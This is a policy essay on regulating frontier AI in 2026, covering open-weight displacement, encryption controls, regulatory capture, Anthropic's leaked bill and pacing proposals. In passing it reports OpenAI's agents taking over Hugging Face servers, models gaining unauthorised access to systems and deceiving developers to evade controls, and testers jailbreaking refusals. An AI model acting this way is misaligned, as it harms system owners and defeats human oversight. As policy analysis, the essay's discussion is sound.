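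Critics immediately predicted that users would switch to open models. In *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Politis reports that Niels Provos, a researcher who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said the policy encouraged companies worldwide to use cheap Chinese open-weight models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the next trading day. But Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.2, and the rise reflects investors' expectations rather than actual use. Gordon adds that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, were all Chinese the week before the article appeared. The order came on the Friday of that week, so it can't explain most of that demand.

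*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through the 19 days without Fable 5. Many switched to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored 69.2% on a standard programming test, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Those users stayed under Anthropic's supervision, and many had little reason to look for another model, since the study found no sign that people with the higher-scoring model got more work done. But the study covers only Claude Code, so it would have missed anyone who left for an open-weight model.

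Higher prices alone are unlikely to push many customers to open-weight models, because those models are already far cheaper. In Gordon's comparison, a million tokens (small chunks of text) of output cost $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5, about 14 times as much. If safety testing added 10% to Fable 5's price, it would cost about 16 times as much. Customers who accept the present difference are paying for quality, so they are more likely to leave if a rule delays the best models or makes those models refuse legitimate work.

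*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examined posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running AI models on one's own machine, supports this. Posters valued privacy and control, and some resented safety filters they saw as paternalistic, comparing them to "a dull knife that can't cut". But they also complained that open models were generally less capable, and turned to closed ones for efficiency. If even these open-model enthusiasts keep using closed models, a modest rule probably won't drive most businesses away from them.

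### What happened with encryption

The United States experienced displacement for longer in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a weapon. Until 1996, companies generally needed a munitions licence to export software that used it, and officials readily approved only short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computer time over eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser.

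Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon reached other countries. Its developers later exported the source code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. Foreign companies also made their own encryption products, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

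Many programs kept the old, weak export settings for compatibility, and as late as 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using them. The rule therefore made the technology less safe, including for Americans.

The controls did leave foreign users of ordinary American browsers with weak encryption for years, which may have been much of what the intelligence agencies wanted. A government that only needs to delay a technology might therefore consider such controls a partial success, even if some people get around them.

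A model whose weights are already public is like encryption software in that anyone can copy the files, and no licence or court order can recall the copies. Training a frontier model is different because it takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas one skilled programmer could write an encryption program like PGP on a home computer. Regulators therefore have a chance to act before a frontier model exists, which they never had with PGP.

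### How far behind open models are

Users have more reason to switch to open models when those models are nearly as good as closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which that day's best open model would plausibly have matched the best closed one. They counted a match as plausible if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that reflected the uncertainty in the scores. The average lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score.

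The four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months, so open models have not been steadily closing the gap.

Both figures probably understate the gap because they leave out unreleased models, as most estimates of China's lag do. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* found that they were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

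The lag matters most for dangerous skills. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

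A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that worked with one click, for roughly $1,000 each. But the lag gives defenders what AISI calls a window to prepare.

A rule that delays release can shorten the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an open model that matches it. If open models are four months behind and a regulator holds each new closed model for three months of testing, the best model the public can use will be only one month ahead of the open ones. Customers would have less reason to pay for the closed model. Defenders would also have less time to use it before open models caught up, unless the regulator gave them access during the tests, as Anthropic did with Project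 Glasswing.

Slowing the training of frontier models would let open models catch up at first, but many open models are trained on closed models' answers, so they might then slow down as well. The risk of pushing AI use into open models is therefore a stronger objection to long release delays than to slower development.

### How long safeguards last after release

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded copy, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts, without undoing the training.

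Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because retraining has less hidden knowledge to bring back. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and AISI, found that models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore dangerous biological knowledge much better than models with ordinary safeguards. But the filtered models could still use such information if someone supplied it, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Filtering is also harder for cyber skills, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

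Developers can estimate the worst case before they release a model's weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 by retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and OpenAI released gpt-oss's weights. This test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests, because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

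### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over open models in July 2026. It came close to the best American models at a much lower cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation.

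Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signers, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signers accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in open models. They think it is dangerous to depend on a few closed models that could all fail or be breached. They also raise a version of Cowen's objection, that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

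Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, had already proposed strict rules for frontier models in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The essay doesn't discuss open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse once people have downloaded them.

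Amodei addressed open weights in a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July. He said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little about misuse, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

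He also disputes the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks the letter wrongly applies an argument about open-source software to AI models. Open-source software can become safer because many people read the code and fix it, but that mostly doesn't work for model weights. He also notes that many signers sell chips, computing services or applications, and would earn more if models were cheap. He adds that researchers who need to inspect a model's weights could do so under supervision, without the developer publishing them.

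Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting to protect its own business. Open-weight models do compete with the service it sells, but they also compete with Google's and OpenAI's, and both companies signed. A more serious weakness in Amodei's plan is that testing would have to be global to be effective, as he acknowledges, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten China too.

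The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example shows that open models can help skilled defenders, but a typical hospital has far less AI expertise than Hugging Face.

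Neither side of the exchange wants to ban open weights, so they disagree less than it seems. The benefits in the letter, such as lower prices and more control for customers, come mostly from ordinary models, while Amodei is worried about the most capable ones. It is still unresolved whether developers should have to pass a test before publishing those models, and who could make a Chinese developer take it.

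### Regulating before release

A regulator that acts before a model's weights are public doesn't have to track down millions of copies. Only a few developers can train a frontier model, and their data centres are hard to hide. The government could require each developer to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's and forbid publication of the weights if the model proves too dangerous. This is the best answer to Cowen's objection, because it would prevent the most dangerous unsupervised use instead of pushing people towards it.

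The main weakness of a domestic rule is that it doesn't bind foreign developers, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. If the United States blocked an American open model that was no better than GLM-5.3, criminals would use GLM-5.3 instead. American developers would lose their customers, and nobody would be safer.

Blocking the release of a true frontier model would achieve more. If an American lab published its best model, everyone would immediately have abilities that open models might otherwise take four to seven months to reach. A rule against publication gives defenders that time to prepare. It can't ensure a much longer delay unless foreign developers also hold back or fall further behind.

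Governments have some influence over foreign releases. Amodei argues that limits on chip sales make it harder to train powerful models outside the reach of American law, whether or not their developers publish them. A country can also regulate companies that host foreign models on its territory. This would bring much ordinary use back under supervision, but it would not stop a criminal from using a private copy.

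China might also stop publishing its best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that China has its own export controls and could restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that treat Chinese open models as insurance against American restrictions could then lose access to the next generation, though they would keep the copies they already had.

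Regulation can also make AI harder to monitor without pushing it into open models. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model gives the company a reason to keep a powerful one for internal use. OpenAI's most capable attacking model was in internal use in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in 2026, would close this gap by requiring companies to report risks from internal use.

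### How thresholds and exemptions change displacement

Exemptions for open models can push AI into those models, even when lawmakers mean to protect small developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from this requirement but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

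The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. This limits the incentive to publish weights, since a company can't escape the strictest duties by making a very large model open.

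But a threshold based on computing power can miss efficient models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2.5. All three are open-weight models below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5, a closed model well above the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone must first identify the danger and argue for the designation.

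A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes less useful as training methods improve, because developers can build equally dangerous models with less of it. Lowering the threshold would catch those models along with many harmless ones. Capability tests avoid this problem, but a regulator can run them only after a model exists, so computing power is still a useful first sign of which developers to watch.

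American proposals have larger gaps. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models doesn't yet cover open ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 bill, would require large companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Mowshowitz points out that it covers only hosted models, since nobody could comply with it for downloaded ones. The exemption is practical, but it leaves out the models that nobody can switch off.

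A company would give away a valuable model to avoid these rules only if the compliance costs were large. The rules are more likely to affect which models customers choose. If closed models wait months for approval and equally capable open ones don't, users have a reason to switch. Applying the same capability test to both removes the open models' advantage among domestic developers, and exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes, spares startups and universities those costs.

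A regulator can also give legitimate users fewer reasons to switch to open models. Security researchers often need help that a model's ordinary filters block, which makes unfiltered open models attractive. Through its vetted tiers, Anthropic offers these researchers the same help on a service it can still monitor.

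## Other ways a regulator can add risk

A central regulator could make AI more dangerous in ways other than Cowen's example of pushing it into open models. Companies can shape the rules in their own favour, politicians can abuse the power to block a model, a pause can end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tests can go out of date. How serious these dangers are depends on how the regulator is designed and what would happen without one.

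### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies influence a regulator so much that it serves them instead of the public. The usual argument is that a large AI company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a startup can. The venture capital firm a16z went further in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, arguing that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source models and deter startups. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, called parts of President Biden's AI order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). He returned to the subject in the July 2026 podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), which presents open models as critical for security and competition and raises the question of what would happen if a few frontier labs dominated AI.

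Dominance by a few labs could reduce the variety of approaches to building AI. Suppose five labs each use a different training method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that all five are flawed is 0.001%. If a rule made every lab use the same method, that chance would rise to 10%. Variety therefore helps people who need at least one trustworthy model, for example to defend a hospital against attacks by the others. But if a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, variety increases the risk, because the chance that at least one of the five methods is flawed is 41%, rather than 10% with a single shared method.

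Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, distrusts the labs for a different reason. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of his June 2026 book, quotes him calling catastrophic risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He argues that AI companies need investors and employers to believe that AI will inevitably replace workers, and that talk of dangerously powerful AI supports this belief. The reviewer replies that a danger can be real even if a company profits from warning about it.

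Doctorow and Horowitz also want different remedies. In December 2025, Doctorow wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that some economists consider regulatory capture inevitable and so argue for abolishing all regulation. He would rather stop monopolies from becoming more powerful than the state.

People who warn of regulatory capture have interests of their own, as did many signers of July's open letter on open weights. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) accuses Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen of backing Trump in 2024 to gain access and power. In Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), Joe Lonsdale warns that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His investment in Anthropic makes this warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, but he also co-founded Palantir, whose chief executive, according to Not Boring's *AI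 is Oil, Not God*, wants to weaken AI developers' hold on business customers.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI companies use their influence to weaken rules. Much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only the largest developers, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Companies that expected the bill to protect them from competitors would have had little reason to fight it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how AI companies and governments capture regulation. The arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. Their count doesn't measure how much capture changed the risk from AI, but it suggests that capture is more likely to produce weak rules than rules that shut out rivals.

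### Anthropic's leaked bill

The dispute over a bill that Anthropic drafted fits this pattern. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

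The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

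Outside evaluators would check the labs' models, but these evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the labs. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Even honest auditors might not be enough if a lab could keep trying new ones. If each had a 70% chance of catching a dangerous model and their mistakes were independent, a lab that tried three and reported only the most favourable result would get the model through 66% of the time.

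Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that would also cover internal use of models. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. But it has no standards or licences for evaluators and would never let the Commerce Department set any. In June Amodei had said that the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators, so the draft was weaker on this point than his own proposal.

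Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the passage on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

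A leading company tried to write the rules for its own industry, which is what critics of regulatory capture fear. But the draft would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government, not from competitors. Hashim attributes this to how the Trump administration had recently treated the company.

### Political use of the power to block models

A regulator that can block unsafe models can also use that power to demand unsafe ones. Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department shows that this worry is realistic. In February 2026, the company refused to give the government a version of its model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the department then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

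Anthropic could still sell to everyone else, and it launched Fable 5 on 9 June after the government spent weeks helping to test the model's safeguards. A licensing body that wanted the same concession could have threatened the company's whole business.

The order that took Fable 5 offline came three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

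The administration said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. *AI #173*, part of Mowshowitz's newsletter, calls such a fix impossible because a model that is good at writing secure code can also find weaknesses in insecure code. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes long negotiations in which Anthropic explained the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic quoted by Agentpedia (2026).

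Even a short suspension gives a government leverage over a lab. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that labs earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up 15% of it. A government that can impose such losses without publishing its evidence could ask for favours unrelated to safety.

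But the United States had no AI regulator with licensing powers in 2026. The government used its powers over procurement and exports, which it would still have if Congress never passed an AI law. A law could make abuse harder by specifying what evidence the government needs and who reviews its decision. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, and Amodei would limit that power to four dangers.

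The leaked bill shows the drawback of such protection. A court test that stops officials from blocking a model on a pretext also slows them down when the model is dangerous. One compromise would let the government suspend a model at once, but only for a few days unless a court extended the order.

### Would open models keep power dispersed?

In a July 2026 interview with Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen argued that open models already stop AI from centralising power. He said many large American companies use open-source AI, often from China, and that by some accounts it is only nine months behind the best closed models. He expects most of the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. He added that the suspension of Fable 5 had made companies keen to use more than one supplier.

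Acemoglu put the probability of a future like this at about 30%, though he said he was making the number up. Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%. Acemoglu answered that investors value the leading labs as if a few winners will take most of the market. Building one large model from as much data as possible also seems to him a centralising approach. He would prefer more specialised models trained on high-quality data for particular tasks.

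He also pointed out a tension in the case for speed. If the market is too competitive for anyone to dominate, the United States and China have little to race for and should cooperate. Cowen could reply that a lead of a few months hardly affects prices but matters a great deal in cyberwarfare. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that open models don't disperse the kind of power governments care about most.

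Open models therefore increase one danger that Cowen has discussed and reduce another. They make it harder for a regulator to monitor AI, as he warned in 2023, but they also make it harder for a government to control everyone's access to it. Acemoglu does not want a powerful central authority over AI either. He has long called for "pro-worker AI", which helps people do new or more skilled work, but told Cowen he would "absolutely not" want a regulator to allow only that kind.

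### A jump after a pause

If a government stops the training of stronger models but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, progress could resume abruptly when the pause ends. If the computing power available for training kept doubling every six months during a two-year pause, the first training run after the pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. If better methods also halved the computing needed each year, that run would be equivalent to using 64 times as much with the methods available before the pause.

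Without the pause, labs would have reached the same level of capability by the same date. The pause adds danger because people would have had no experience with the models in between, where they might have seen warning signs.

Fudenberg and Koh leave this possibility out of their model of racing and pacing. A firm that pauses there keeps the capability it had, and after restarting it can go no faster than before. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the lost progress builds up during the pause and arrives all at once when it ends. If the firms were exactly at the safety line when they paused, they restart at a distance above it of

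(*s* − *g*) × *T*,

where *g* is the speed at which safety improves and *T* is the length of the pause. In their main example *g* is one half. If half of the lost progress has built up, the firms restart exactly at the safety line. If all of it has, a pause of two time units leaves them one unit above the line, the same distance as if they had raced throughout. The pause would then have postponed the danger without reducing it. If only a quarter has built up, they restart half a unit below the line and are safer than when they stopped.

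A jump is therefore most likely after a long pause that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date. It is less likely if the pause discourages companies from building data centres. Ball suspects nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve only the customers a government approves, and investors would probably be just as wary of a long ban on training.

A gradual restart can prevent the jump. If the limit on training runs doubled every three months, labs would take a year to use a 16-fold increase in computing power, and evaluators could test the models at each step. But somebody has to enforce the limit after the pause, and nobody will be able to if the pause ends because a new government repeals it or a rival breaks an agreement.

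Nobody has ever paused the whole frontier, so there is no direct evidence of how large a jump would follow. OpenAI's pause in 2026 showed only that one company can hold back its largest training run while smaller experiments continue. Such experiments could also let methods build up during a longer pause.

### Rules that go out of date

If lawmakers write rules before they know what a danger looks like, the rules can miss it. Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first because stricter ones written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work while missing the most serious risks. But if lawmakers wait until people understand a technology's effects, it may be too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

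California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is already outdated. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so this definition would exclude the incident. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this increases the risk of a catastrophe, a condition that is open to dispute.

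LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* concludes that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the break-in. It also finds important gaps in Europe, where the duty to report depends on a disputed definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

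From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The department can only advise, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so the legislature must still pass any changes. By METR's measure, AI time horizons now grow about eightfold in the year between reviews. Letting an agency update the definitions itself would be faster, but would also give companies and politicians more opportunities to influence them.

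### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

Without a regulator, the public depends on companies to admit their failures. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But companies have less reason to disclose failures that nobody else has noticed, and the RubyGems case suggests that voluntary reporting is patchy.

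New York, Illinois and California have passed laws to change this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) details New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) details Illinois's. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives California's deadlines.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
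| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws give companies and politicians relatively little to abuse, because a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't let officials choose which models people may use. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold exempts most of the startups that Horowitz wants to protect, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

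Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on the information. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the text of SB 53 against ten principles of good governance and found only partial or vague agreement, but this doesn't show how the law affects accidents. California does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, and the summary will leave out the companies' names. No public evidence yet shows that any of the three laws has made AI safer or more dangerous. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override these laws.

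Audits have better evidence behind them, though it comes from another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluators have a harder job, since they can't measure a model's danger the way auditors measure smoke. But the result supports Bullock's complaint about letting labs hire evaluators who answer to nobody else.

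### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a middle option between a government agency and a free market in audits. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the results.

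Private regulators could pay for expertise that governments lack and compete to find better tests. Having several regulators would also preserve some variety and make it harder for one official to block a model for political reasons. But AI companies would prefer a lenient regulator, as banks preferred lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would have to catch lenient regulators by their results, which is possible for frequent harms such as fraud. With a catastrophe that might happen only once, a careless regulator could have the same perfect record as a careful one for years.

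No country has tried this system on frontier AI, so nobody knows whether it would lower the risk. Amodei lists it as one way to organise testing. Anthropic's draft kept the private evaluators but dropped the licences, which are the part meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

### Liability with insurance

Requiring developers to pay for the harm they cause, and to insure against it, comes closest to the decentralised system that Cowen asked economists to model. Courts would decide compensation after an accident. Insurers would set premiums beforehand and could insist on safeguards, so no central agency would have to approve each model.

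Compulsory insurance could also solve the problem of optimistic developers that Guerreiro and colleagues identified. In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay only 0.4 per user for possible harm, so it released a product that brought a benefit of 1. An insurer that shared the regulator's estimate of the risk would charge at least 1.2, and the developer would hold the product back.

The remedy works only if the insurance covers enough of the damage. If the insurer covers half, the premium falls to 0.6. The developer expects to pay another 0.2 itself, so its total expected cost is 0.8 and it releases the product after all. In nuclear power, for example, private insurers would not cover the largest possible losses, so American law has capped what the industry must pay for an accident since 1957.

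Insurers also set prices from past claims, and a new frontier model has none, so they would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as a regulator. There is no evidence yet that liability and insurance reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The system can't work even in principle for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

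## Setting a pace with all three objections in view

Each of Cowen's objections limits what a pacing rule can achieve. How much safety a month of delay adds depends on how fast people learn to make AI safer. The number of months available depends on how far behind the rival is, and the share of the danger that the rule covers depends on displacement. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 are specific enough to check against these limits.

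### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes four ways for the US government to slow the leading companies. The main aim is to reduce the chance that AI permanently takes control from people.

1. **A pause on capabilities.** Companies may not improve their best models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
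2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies must use, for example, at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for building stronger models.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. **A cap on monthly risk.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

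A pause is the easiest option to set up, but during one, companies could still prepare training data for later and their staff could find more efficient methods. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

Minimum shares require someone to decide what counts as safety research. Most research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The Project would make companies publish what they do with the safety share. A company that used that share to build stronger models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

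A lag on research models delays when an AI could sabotage the training of its successor. It also does little harm if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that self-improvement is near have less reason to object.

The Project thinks a risk cap would be the best of the four if assessors could apply it well, because it rewards anything that makes a company safer, such as withdrawing a model that staff catch misbehaving. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every company the same way.

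The example cap is also high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. No one could tell from outcomes whether a company was obeying the cap, because even a company with a 5% monthly risk would get through a year without a catastrophe 54% of the time, compared with 89% for a company with a 1% monthly risk.

### Amodei's case for pacing

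In September, Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and other company heads then supported his argument. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

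He also sees a need for urgency because he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three parts. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

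In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

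The 14-day wait is a version of the AI Futures Project's lag on research models, about a twentieth as long. Two weeks may be enough to notice an obvious fault in a new model, but not to complete much of the research Amodei wants the extra time for.

### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

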